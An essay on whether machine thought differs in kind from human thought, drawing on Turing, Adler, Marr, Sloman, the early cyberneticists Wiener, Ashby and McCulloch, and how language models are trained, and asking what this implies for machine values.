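# Whether machine thought would differ in kind from human thought, and what follows for machine values

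## What a difference in kind between minds would be

Since engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, people have argued about whether a thinking machine would think as humans do. Some hold that it would do what human minds do, only faster or with fewer mistakes. Others expect its thought to differ in kind. The dispute matters in practice because many people infer that a mind that thinks differently will also have different values, meaning the standing preferences by which it ranks outcomes and actions. These arguments depend mostly on the phrase "different in kind", which the people who use it often leave undefined.

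### Turing's objection to his own test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he found too vague, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a computer, and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator guesses wrong about as often as he would in a version of the game where a man tries to pass for a woman. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of guessing right after five minutes of questions.

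Turing also saw that the imitation game favours the human player. A man who tried to pass for a computer would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and nobody would conclude that he cannot think. A machine might likewise fail the game while doing "something which ought to be described as thinking but which is very different" from what people do. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if someone builds a machine that plays the game well. This reply works for machines that pass, but it leaves open whether a machine that fails may still think. It also leaves open whether a machine that passes reaches its answers in anything like the human way, since the interrogator sees only the typed answers.

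The claim that machines think differently from people is incompatible with the claim that they do not think, though the two are easily confused. Anyone who makes the first claim grants that machines think. Suppose a chess program examines millions of positions where a grandmaster considers a few. This difference supports the view that the program plays by different means. For it to support the view that the program does not think, we would also have to assume that nothing counts as thinking unless it proceeds as human thinking does. Turing's example of the man posing as a computer counts against that assumption.

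In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao describe how people come to adopt the premise that machine thought differs in kind after machines succeed at a task. Playing chess well seemed a fair measure of intelligence until programs beat the masters, and then most people dropped it. Klowden and Tao also notice a double standard. People forgive one another for uneven abilities and for answers that come from rote memory or lucky word association, but treat the same failings in an AI system as proof of what it really is. Dropping the chess test may still have been right, because people may have learned from the programs that chess requires less thought than they had assumed.

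### Degree, threshold and kind

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler defined terms for such disputes in his 1967 book *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*. He was writing about how humans differ from other animals, but his definitions also apply to machines, and he brought machines in himself at the decisive point of his argument.

Two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it. Adler's *Intellect* (2020), a reprint from one of his later books, gives the example of two runways of unequal length. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. One such property is enough to make a difference in kind. Additional ones make an observer surer of the difference but don't make it greater. Things that differ in kind can still differ in degree in other ways.

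Adler's definition of a difference in kind is easy to meet. Economos (1968) observed in *Identity and "The Difference"* that, by his standard, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Any computer also differs in kind from any person in many ways, such as having no liver. So the claim that machine thought differs in kind has almost no content until someone names the property that differs and explains why one has it and the other lacks it.

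Some apparent differences in kind are really differences of degree. In a public lecture, *The continuity of nature, part 1*, Adler (1966) illustrated this with a rainbow crossed by black bands. The colours on either side of a band look like separate kinds only because the shades between them are missing. On Adler's reading, Darwin thought species looked separate because extinction had removed the intermediate varieties. Intermediates are always possible between things that differ in degree, but impossible between things that truly differ in kind. This has some relevance to machines, since engineers can build intermediates that never existed in nature.

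Adler's most useful distinction concerns what lies underneath a real difference in kind. Cool a glass of water from 20 degrees Celsius to 10 and then to 1, and it stays liquid; the molecules merely move more slowly. At 0 degrees, under ordinary pressure, it turns into rigid ice. Ice has a rigidity that water lacks, so the two differ in kind, and yet the whole difference comes from a quantity that has passed a critical value. Adler called such a difference superficial. Economos put the definition into symbols, which come to this. Let P be an underlying quantity and N a threshold. Then x and y differ superficially in kind with respect to a property Q when x has Q, y lacks Q, and the reason is that

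P(y) < N < P(x),

or the same with the inequalities reversed, as with ice, where the quantity has to fall. "Superficial" here does not mean unimportant. People can walk on ice. If extra memory and speed were all it took to turn a program that cannot hold a conversation into one that can, the two programs would differ superficially in kind, however large the consequences.

A radical difference in kind is one that no underlying difference of degree explains. For example, seven is odd and eight is even, and no threshold of size explains this, because nine is odd again. Adler declined to give an example from physical nature because he expected someone to find a difference of degree underlying any he proposed. The only candidate he defended was human conceptual thought. Economos sets out his argument in two premises. The first is that concepts are universal, as the concept of a dog covers all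 dogs, seen and unseen. The second is that nothing physical is universal, because whatever exists in matter is a particular thing. Adler concluded that concepts do not exist in matter, and that the brain is necessary but not sufficient for conceptual thought. Economos rejected the inference. A spoken word is a particular sound, and nobody takes the word's generality to show that the sound is immaterial. In the same way, she argued, a person may think of a universal by means of a particular brain state. Her reply seems right, and it removes the main reason for expecting human thought to be an exception.

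Adler was willing to give up the argument if an experiment went against it. In *Man and machine, part 1*, another lecture in the same series, Adler (1966) went back to the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes, who held that no machine could reply appropriately to everything anyone might say to it. In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, the text of a lecture from August 1967, Adler (2007) took Turing's game as the modern form of that challenge. He argued that if a machine made of wires and transistors could converse as people do, then matter can think, and the human difference is only superficial. Repeated failure would make a radical difference more probable but would not prove it. He expected an answer within 50 to 150 years.

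Klowden and Tao write that present language models have effectively passed the Turing test. If so, Adler was committed to giving up the radical difference. But he also concluded that such a machine would think conceptually "as man thinks", and passing the test does not support that. A transcript records the machine's answers but not how it arrived at them, which is the issue Turing had raised in his objection.

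### One sum, three methods

The British neuroscientist David Marr provided the standard way to separate these matters in his book *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982. He argued that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical material that carries out those steps.

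Addition is a good example. One of the specimen questions in Turing's paper is to add 34,957 to 70,764, and the correct answer is 105,721. A child with a pencil works from the right. Seven and four make eleven, so the child writes 1 and carries 1. Five, six and the carried 1 make twelve, so the child writes 2 and carries 1 again, and continues this way through the remaining columns. With only the hundred sums of single digits and the rule for carrying, the child can add numbers of any length. A clerk with an abacus sets out the first number as beads on wires, adds the second number wire by wire, and exchanges every ten beads on one wire for a single bead on the next. A librarian with a printed table of every pair of numbers up to five digits, each with its sum, could find the pair and copy out the answer without adding. The table would need ten billion entries and could not be used to add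 six-digit numbers.

The child, the clerk and the librarian compute the same function for numbers of up to five digits, so they agree at the computational level. The child and the librarian can both work with ink and paper, in which case they differ only in procedure. The child and the clerk use different materials but follow nearly the same procedure. Both add place by place and carry, but pushing ten beads aside is not quite the same operation as remembering a 1, so how closely their procedures match depends on how finely one describes the steps. Anyone who says that two systems "think alike" therefore needs to specify the level and, at the algorithmic level, how finely they are describing the steps.

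Behaviour can still hint at procedure. In Turing's specimen exchange, the player pauses for about thirty seconds and then answers 105621, which is wrong by exactly 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but a person would get this answer by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens to the hundreds. The librarian would have little reason to make that mistake. Timing is also evidence, because adding in columns takes longer as the numbers grow, while looking up an entry in a well-indexed table hardly does. From the answers and their timing, an observer might build a fair but circumstantial case about the method.

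Similarity of material is much less informative. Turing warned against attaching importance to the fact that computers and nervous systems both use electricity. Charles Babbage designed his nineteenth-century Analytical Engine to be purely mechanical, yet it was in theory equivalent to the electronic machines of 1950, so electricity could not be what mattered. Turing advised anyone looking for similarities to look for "mathematical analogies of function".

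### A space with many divisions

Adler wanted to know on which side of a single line human beings stand. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, argued in his 1984 paper "The structure of the space of possible minds" that the search for such a line was misguided. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote (quoted in Ball 2022). Sloman proposed to treat people, animals and machines alike as behaving systems and to compare the mechanisms behind their behaviour, starting with devices as simple as a thermostat or an engine's speed controller. He thought it fruitless to divide the world into things with minds and things without, and no better to place them on a smooth scale from less mind to more. He concluded that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy" (reprinted in Mind Matters' *AI expert*), but has many discontinuities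 and many extremes instead of two.

Sloman later added, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, that one must study both the designs of different minds and the requirements they meet, which he called their niches. Other writers have taken up the phrase. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan's (2018) space includes extraterrestrial intelligence, forms of biological intelligence that could have evolved but never did, and every AI system that people might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equates minds with software and then proves that there are infinitely many of them. The proof depends on that premise, which Adler would have rejected.

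One example of a division in this space comes from Turing's account of the digital computer. Suppose one machine can only work through its list of instructions from top to bottom, while a second also obeys instructions of the form "if this store contains 0, go to that instruction; otherwise carry on". The second machine can repeat a sequence of steps until some condition holds. Greater speed would not give the first machine this ability, and a longer list would only postpone the point at which it stops.

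This case raises a difficulty for Adler's scheme. The difference between the two machines is explained by how their parts are arranged, not by a threshold in some quantity, so by his definition it looks radical, even though it involves nothing immaterial. Adler might answer that the extra wiring is only a difference in the number of parts. But if that answer is accepted here, it applies to every physical difference, so none could be radical and the word would mean "immaterial". It is more useful to keep his definition as worded and accept that two wholly physical minds could differ radically in design.

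If Sloman is right, one has to compare human and machine thought one respect at a time. Six respects recur in the debate:

- Origin: evolution and upbringing form human minds, while engineers build machines and train them on data.
- Procedure: a machine may or may not reach its answers by steps like a person's, which is a question at Marr's algorithmic level.
- Judgement: a person can decide what matters in a case and answer for the decision. Perhaps a machine only calculates by criteria that someone else has given it.
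- Need: an animal has to eat and stay alive, and it is unclear whether anything is at stake for a machine in the same way.
- Concepts: a machine might sort the world by other distinctions than people do, including some that people lack.
- Values: a machine might rank outcomes and actions differently.

Two minds can be alike in one of these respects and differ in another. So an argument that machines would have strange values because they think by strange procedures needs a premise that connects procedures to values.

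### How a language model is made

The AI systems in this argument are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its makers set the weights in two stages.

In pretraining, developers collect an enormous amount of text, most of it by human writers, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "water freezes at zero degrees", a good network gives "Celsius" a high probability. The training program then checks which token came next and computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives one of about 4.6. The program then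 adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in rules of grammar, facts of geography or a method of addition. The network learns whatever helps it predict the text, and after pretraining it can continue a sermon as readily as a quarrel or a computer program.

Post-training turns the network into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations that show the behaviour they want. They also score answers that the network produces and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may come from human raters, from another model trained to predict what raters prefer, or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. Klowden and Tao stress that the models depend heavily on human-produced data and a great deal of human feedback.

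In Marr's terms, training determines much at the computational level and little at the algorithmic level. The error and the score depend mainly on the network's output, so any internal procedure that produces the right output will do, provided training can find it. A model that adds correctly might have memorised sums like the librarian, carry digits like the child, or use a method that schools don't teach. Its developers may be unable to tell which, even though they know the training program completely. Turing wanted to allow such a machine in his game, one that works although its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates because they used a largely experimental method.

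### One category, or an alien one

Klowden and Tao suggest thinking about human and artificial intelligence the way astronomers learned to think about the Earth and the other planets. Ancient astronomers put the Earth at the centre of the universe and thought it differed in nature from the heavens. Later astronomers found that it is one planet among many, under the same laws as the rest, and people went on caring about it as before. In their view, human intelligence has held a similar place at the centre, and people are now discovering or creating other "planets" of intelligence. They put human and artificial intelligence in the same category of being, "with many distinctive differences".

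Others prefer the word "alien", as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI did in his title "An Alien Mind". Klowden and Tao argue for a common category, but their paper contains much of the evidence that could support this view. They report that advanced models solve hard mathematical problems without directly reproducing human methods, such as trying special cases and generalising from them. They also found that, as of the paper's publication in March 2026, the same system might assert that all odd numbers are prime and then answer a difficult question more accurately than an expert. Another of their examples is AlphaProof, a system built to produce formally checkable mathematics. A computer verified its proofs for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although they contained redundant steps and others that nobody could explain. A human mathematician and AlphaProof can thus prove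 the same result in quite different ways.

A machine mind could belong to the same space of possible minds as ours and still differ from ours in kind, as a triangle and a circle do, though both are plane figures. On Shanahan's account, that space includes extraterrestrials, if there are any, and they would be thoroughly alien. The astronomical comparison also suggests that the same principles govern every mind, but it supports this less well than it seems to. Astronomers had laws of motion that they could test on one planet after another. Nobody has comparable laws for minds, and Klowden and Tao offer their Copernican view only as one possibility. Calling a machine mind "alien" overstates the difference unless the speaker says in which respect it is alien. The word may well describe a language model's procedures, but it fits the model's origin badly, since pretraining consists of predicting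 what humans wrote.

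## Purpose as feedback, and the cybernetic case for likeness

The founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued that machines can act with purpose and correct their own errors, so purpose does not make animals different in kind from machines. This contradicted a view still common in the 1940s, that a machine acts blindly, whereas a cat hunts in order to eat. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948, but its basic argument dates from 1943.

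### The torpedo and the cat

The argument came out of war work. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to calculate from an aircraft's track where it would be when a shell arrived. Asaro writes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the predictor never worked very well, but that the two men learned from it how much depends on feedback, the use of a system's own results to correct what it does next. They developed the idea further with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

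In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed studying living things and machines by the same method. The observer records how an object changes its surroundings and how those changes depend on outside events, and ignores the object's material and internal structure. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone's behaviour is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event.

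They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague and used examples to clarify it. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move toward any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because reaching the target is part of how it works.

What makes the torpedo different is negative feedback: the distance still separating it from its goal controls what it does next. Suppose it is heading 20 degrees to the left of a ship, and its steering gear removes half of the remaining error every second. The error falls to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. In general, if the gear removes a fraction k of the error e at each step, then

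next error = (1 − k) × e,

and the error dies away for any k between 0 and 2. With k at 2.5 the torpedo turns much too hard. An error of 20 degrees to the left becomes 30 to the right, then 45 to the left, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and his co-authors recognised the same failure in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient sits quietly at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, until the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in voluntary movement.

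A hunting cat predicts where the mouse will be and runs there. An amoeba only follows whatever attracts it, as does a torpedo that always steers toward the present source of a noise. But some machines can predict too, so prediction does not separate machines from animals, and the torpedo and the cat belong to the same class, that of active, purposeful behaviour with feedback. Higher orders of prediction involve foreseeing more paths. The cat has to foresee only the mouse's path, while a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee both the stone's and the target's. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought the apparent gap between humans and other mammals might partly be that humans can manage higher orders of prediction. In Adler's terms, that would be a superficial difference at most.

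The paper states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also lists purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct on the way. These statements are consistent only if seeing the frog before the strike counts as feedback, which stretches the word. The main idea still holds. Older accounts of purpose had suggested that a future event, such as the capture of a mouse, somehow causes the present chase. On the feedback account, the present error alone causes the chase, so purpose is compatible with ordinary determinism.

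Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore concluded that no quality had yet been found that organisms had and machines lacked, or the reverse. They limited this claim to behaviour and found "deep differences" inside the two. A television set of the time scanned its picture one point at a time, at about 20 million points a second, while the human eye uses some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods in parallel. In Marr's terms, they claimed likeness in what a system does and granted large differences in material and probably in procedure. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch gave a reason for thinking that the material matters little: the feedback loop carries information, and considerations of energy are irrelevant.

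### Ashby's homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a mechanism could acquire the right connections by itself. Engineers connect a torpedo's rudder so that it turns the right way, but nobody does this for a kitten. When a kitten first meets a fire, it may sniff at it, stalk it or walk into it, but later it sits close enough to keep warm without getting burned. Asaro credits Ashby with publishing the central ideas of cybernetics as early as 1940, three years before the American paper.

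In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) began with what he called essential variables, the quantities that an animal must keep within limits to stay alive. Systolic blood pressure is one, because a man will soon die if his drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, but the length of his hair is not. Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. By this definition, sweating is adaptive, and so is an experienced cat's choice of a place by the fire.

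To test his theory he built a machine, the homeostat, and described it in print in 1948. It has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that carries a wire dipping into a trough of water. A unit sends out no current when its magnet is central, and more current the further the magnet swings away. This current goes to the other three units, where it passes through coils that turn their magnets. One setting determines which way each incoming current pushes the magnet, and another determines what fraction of the current gets through. With some combinations of settings, all four magnets return to the centre after a push, but with others each movement causes a larger one and the magnets swing further and further away.

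So far this is ordinary feedback. Ashby's innovation was a second loop around the first, the "double feedback loop" of *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. The magnet's position plays the part of an essential variable, with limits at about 45 degrees on either side. As long as the magnet stays inside them, the settings stay as they are. If it goes beyond them, a relay closes and a stepping switch moves to its next position, which puts in new settings. After two or three seconds, if the magnet is still too far out, the switch moves again. Ashby had taken the values on the switches from a published table of random numbers, so a new setting bears no relation to the fault that brought it in. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, which gives

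25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625

combinations. Time's *The Thinking Machine*, a magazine report on the homeostat, described these as 390,625 "possible ways out of discomfort". That is a mistake, since many of the combinations are themselves unstable.

One of Ashby's recordings follows three of the units through a fault. He connected them in a ring, so that unit 1 acted on unit 2, unit 2 on unit 3, and unit 3 on unit 1. Magnet 2 moved the same way as magnet 1, and magnet 3 the same way as magnet 2, but unit 3 pushed magnet 1 the opposite way. When the operator pushed magnet 1 down, the other two followed it down, and unit 3 then drove magnet 1 back up. If + stands for a link that passes a movement on in the same direction, and − for a link that reverses it, the effect of going once round the ring is

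(+)(+)(−) = −,

which is negative feedback. The operator then reversed the link from 2 to 3. The product became (+)(−)(−) = +, so every small movement came back round the ring as a push in the same direction. The magnets ran away, and the stepping switch that controlled the link from 1 to 2 started to move. It stopped at a setting that reversed this link too. The product was now (−)(−)(−) = −, and the ring was stable again. When the operator pushed magnet 1 down once more, magnet 2 went up, magnet 3 went down, and magnet 1 returned to the centre.

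The search takes a varying number of steps. In a run with a single unit, the first new setting corrected one reversal, but after the next reversal three settings failed before the fourth succeeded.

### Adaptation without foresight

The homeostat compensates for faults that its builder did not foresee, although nothing in it represents the fault, predicts the effect of a setting or compares one setting with another. After finishing the machine, Ashby joined two of its magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. The machine became unstable, and its switches moved until it was stable again. When the operator removed the fibre, the machine became unstable once more, so the stability of the new settings had depended on the fibre. Ashby compared this with an automatic pilot. An autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round will make every roll worse until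 the aircraft is lost. A homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until it reached the homeostat's limit, and would then change its settings until one levelled the wings.

Ashby thought that learning in animals works on this principle, and he likened it to natural selection, since unstable arrangements destroy themselves and stable ones remain. On this view the system's "goal" is whatever arrangement survives. He remarked that a medieval scientist would have said that a pendulum seeks the centre, and he was willing to call such behaviour goal-seeking, provided that nobody read any metaphysics into it. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, adds that Ashby saw the evolution of species in the same way, as a return to equilibrium that only appears purposeful, and that Wiener called the idea "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day". Both men removed the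 line between animal and machine, Wiener by arguing with his co-authors that some machines really have purposes, and Ashby by giving an account that makes the purposes of animals look less special than people had supposed.

The homeostat supports Ashby's conclusion about means better than his conclusion about goals. No plan specified the machine's settings, but Ashby chose the 45-degree limit on its magnets' swing. He acknowledged that a system with its limits in the wrong place may seek an inappropriate goal, and gave the example of a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain and whose mother found her leaning against a hot stove. Natural selection has placed animals' limits roughly where danger begins. A magnet that swings to 60 degrees does the homeostat no harm, so staying within the limit preserves only an arrangement of settings, whereas an animal that stays within its limits preserves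 itself. In a later edition, Ashby claimed that every isolated deterministic system moves toward equilibrium. The notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states and never settle.

Ashby's claim of likeness also went further than the 1943 paper's. He wanted to copy the brain's procedure, so he said his machine ought to fail where brains fail. In some cases it does. The homeostat cannot cope with a danger that gives no gradual warning, and neither can a pike that swims into a sheet of glass or an animal in a well-made trap. These shared failures are only weak evidence of likeness, though, because anything that learns only from its errors would fail in the same places. Such a system has no foresight, so it has to meet a danger before it can adapt to it.

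Ashby was frank about the differences. A puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day, but the homeostat fails completely until it succeeds completely. When it adapts to new conditions it usually loses its adaptation to the old ones, while a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. The search also becomes hopelessly slow. Suppose that one setting in ten is stable in any given environment, that the environments are independent, and that a setting for one environment takes a second to find. A setting that suits N environments at once then takes on average

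t = (1/10) × 10^N seconds.

This is 100 seconds for three environments and about 3.2 billion centuries for twenty. Ashby concluded that brains do not work like one large homeostat, and went on to study systems whose parts can adapt more or less separately. The machine proves that blind trial and error can produce adaptive behaviour, which many people had doubted, but it does not show that human learning mostly happens this way.

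### McCulloch's machines with appetites

Whereas the homeostat dealt only with switches and magnets, McCulloch (1952), in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, considered machines that have to deal with one another. He called a feedback loop appetitive if it runs through the outside world to a target there, as a homing torpedo's does. He argued that a machine among other appetitive machines will have to treat them as appetitive, even if only to use them for its own ends. McCulloch conceded that this falls short of Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids treating people merely as means, but thought that it might be enough for an ethic of "enlightened selfishness".

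McCulloch's example was a society of machines that play chess by radio. Each has a feedback circuit that makes it seek games and another that makes it try to win. Nobody has told a new machine the rules, but its opponents break off the game whenever it makes an illegal move. Since it can play only with a willing opponent, it learns to make legal moves. McCulloch called such a machine ethical, because it acquires its conduct from dealings with others. He called a machine moral if its makers had programmed the rules into it, and virtuous if they had wired it so that it could not break them. All of them might play equally well, but only the ethical machine could learn draughts or Go in a society that played those instead. Its drawback is that it never knows the rules for certain. If it has concluded that nobody may move two pieces at once, it will suffer "consternation" the first time an opponent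 castles.

McCulloch thought that people are virtuous in their instincts, moral in what their families have instilled, and ethical as far as life in society has educated them. He even suggested that human ethical conduct could be understood as that of a computing machine with two feedbacks, a desire to play and a desire to win. In his abstract, he admitted that even this assumes more than is needed. If opponents also leave when a beginner loses too often, the desire to play is enough, and the machine will learn what winning is.

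The premise that one appetitive machine must treat another as appetitive is plausible if it means that the first must predict what the second will try to do. A player who ignores the opponent's aims will lose. But this kind of prediction has no ethical content, as when a cat catches a mouse by anticipating that it will try to escape.

The restraint in McCulloch's example depends on two other assumptions, that his machines want something they can get only from a willing partner and that the partner is free to leave. If two machines wanted electricity instead and had to share a single socket, neither would have any reason to respect the other. A machine strong enough to stop its opponent from leaving would have no reason to respect the rules either. The machine also learns whatever its partners tolerate. McCulloch noted that if an opponent cheats consistently, the machine will take the cheating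 to be one of the rules, which he compared to the conduct of politicians.

McCulloch himself limited the argument to two players. With three, any two can combine against the third, as the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games shows, and McCulloch said that nobody could yet predict what would follow. So the argument establishes that machines would learn to cooperate if they depended on one another's willing cooperation and had about equal power to withdraw it. The same is probably true of people, and to this extent the argument supports the case for likeness.

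McCulloch also gave a reason to doubt that animals or machines have a single scale of values. Three circuits, A, B and C, might each drive an animal toward a different end. If A inhibits B, B inhibits C, and A inhibits C, the ends form a hierarchy with A at the top. If C inhibits A instead, they form a loop with no top. He reported, without naming a study, that hungry and sexually deprived male rats choose food over sex, sex over avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock over food. Six nerve cells are enough for such a loop, and he saw no reason to expect a hierarchy to have greater survival value. A creature wired this way has consistent preferences between any two of the ends but no overall ranking, so a machine with goals need not have a highest one.

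### Whether feedback leaves out wanting

All these arguments use words such as "purpose", "appetite" and "desire" for what a circuit does. A natural objection is that, used this way, the words describe behaviour and leave out the wanting. Ashby told Time that his machine was "comfortable" with its magnets centred and "uncomfortable" otherwise, and that it really thought, at least in the sense that it acted on its own when its situation changed. The magazine replied that a seesaw, a compass needle and a sunflower do the same.

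Ashby answered that the homeostat acts in a more complicated way and adjusts to a greater variety of circumstances. This sounds like a difference of degree, but his own theory contains a better reply. A compass needle always responds to a push in the same way, while the homeostat replaces a response that fails. This distinguishes the homeostat from the needle, but it doesn't show that the homeostat feels any discomfort.

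The American philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 paper in 1950. He argued that an observer cannot tell what a machine's goal is without tacitly bringing in human purposes, and that an act is purposeful because of what the agent desires and believes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Their main example, quoted in *The Things We Do*, is a car that pursues a man along a road. They thought it made no difference to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a driver or a mechanism with artificial senses was steering.

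The example works as far as behaviour goes, since the man on the road would have to run in either case. But Taylor was asking what makes the pursuit purposeful, and the reply assumes that behaviour settles this. The original paper was less strict. It based the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary action. When we decide to drink, for example, we choose the drink and leave the muscles to follow. But the paper then applied the concept by a method that leaves awareness out.

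A further difficulty is that a system can pursue a goal that does not exist. A cat may wait for an hour at a hole that the mouse has left by another exit. The cat receives no signal from the mouse and has no distance between them to reduce, yet it is plainly hunting. *Analysis of Purposive Systems*, a 1978 paper by the American control theorist William Powers, offers a solution. Powers argued that a natural control system can be organised only around the effects that reach its own inputs, not around those that interest an observer. The cat's goal is then a certain state of its own senses, which it can pursue whether or not there is a mouse. This also meets part of Taylor's objection, because an experimenter can find the goal by disturbing inputs one at a time and noting which the system restores. For a torpedo that steers by sound, the goal might turn out to be equal loudness in two microphones,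 which a decoy that made the right noise would satisfy as well as a ship.

A clockwork mouse may deceive a cat in the same way, but the cat that catches it is still hungry and will look for something else. The simple torpedo has nothing that corresponds to hunger. The homeostat has at least a rough equivalent in its second loop, which changes the machine's behavior for as long as an essential variable is out of bounds. If wanting is a state of this kind, machines can have it. The philosopher Hans Jonas later objected that wanting is not such a state, because a living thing must keep acting to exist, whereas the homeostat can stand for years switched off, or with its magnets out of place, and come to no harm.

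## Early arguments that machines would outgrow their designers

Ashby's homeostat tried random settings until its magnets stayed near the centre, and so found settings he had not planned. A few years later he used the same principle to argue against the old claim that no machine can go beyond its maker. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Babbage's Analytical Engine could originate nothing and could do only what people know how to order it to do. If this holds for every machine, a thinking machine could at best be a fast copy of human thought. Between 1951 and 1960 Ashby, Turing and Wiener all argued that her claim does not hold for machines that learn. Wiener also asked what such machines would do with the purposes people give them.

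### A chess player that beats its designer

Ashby's 1952 article "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" used chess as an example of a broader question. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his reprinted papers, Ashby was asking whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. The argument from design, a traditional argument for the existence of God, assumes that it cannot.

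Ashby argued that a machine can outplay its designer if it learns from its own experience. A random source supplies many ways of playing, and the results of games determine which ones the machine keeps. The designer only has to build a mechanism that tries one way of playing and changes it after a loss.

Suppose a machine can play in 1,024 ways and its designer has no idea which is best. A bit is the information needed to settle one choice between two equally likely options, so finding the best way takes ten bits (2^10 = 1,024). The machine has to get all ten from the results of its games, because the designer can't supply them. If every game ends in a win or a loss, each result supplies at most one bit, so the machine needs at least ten games. In practice it needs far more, because a single result seldom rules out half the possibilities.

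The claim that nothing comes out of a machine that did not go in is true only if what goes in includes what the machine learns after it is built. The introduction to Ashby's papers concludes that the true designer of a machine that learns is its explicit designer together with its environment. Similarly, a chess pupil can beat his teacher because he has also learned from other games.

### Intelligence as appropriate selection

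In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) extended the argument to problems that nobody can solve, especially in economics and government. He thought that waiting for a genius would not help, because few people score above 150 on intelligence tests and none score above 200. He compared this with physical power, where the real advance came from James Watt's engine, which drew on power outside the body, rather than from breeding stronger slaves, as the Romans may have dreamed of doing. A modern workman commands a thousand horsepower, about ten thousand times what his muscles supply. Ashby remarked that an amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. The figure means little, because horsepower measures an amount, while an IQ only ranks a person among other people. Ashby needed a quantity that a machine could multiply, and he used selection.

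Ashby asked where answers come from, rather than what intelligence "really" is. Any random sequence contains every answer if it is long enough. A child may doodle the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding air molecules are read as a code, this equation appears in every cubic centimetre of air more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the child is just as likely to write that the sum is 2. After mathematical training he writes fewer formulas, because he has learned to reject the wrong ones. Ashby concluded that genius is remarkable for sorting ideas, and that people are wrong to admire it for producing new ones, since any source of noise can do that.

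On this view, a person answering a test question, an animal keeping its essential variables within limits, and a machine solving a problem are all making an appropriate selection from a set of possibilities. In Adler's terms, a machine that selected better than any person would differ from people only in degree.

A critic might still object that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. Ashby compared this with what a medieval engineer might have said about levers and pulleys, that no machine can amplify a man's power because it never gives out more work than he puts in. Yet a single stoker keeps a factory running by shovelling coal. He breaks no law of physics, since his small effort brings in the much larger energy of the coal. A designer can likewise make a small selection that brings in a larger one. Ashby imagined hesitating between two plumbers, Brown and Green,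 and deciding on Green, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, and her selection amounts to

log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

The arithmetic is right, but the secretary needs to know little more than the alphabet, because the telephone company did the hard part when it put the names in order. Ashby also mentioned a garden sieve, which selects thousands of stones from the soil and has no intelligence. Amplifying selection is evidently easier than amplifying intelligence. The introduction to his papers reports a better definition from a later article, which calls a device highly intelligent if it uses information efficiently to achieve a high degree of appropriate selection. By this standard, a chess machine that finds the best of its 1,024 ways of playing after twenty games is more intelligent than one that needs twenty thousand.

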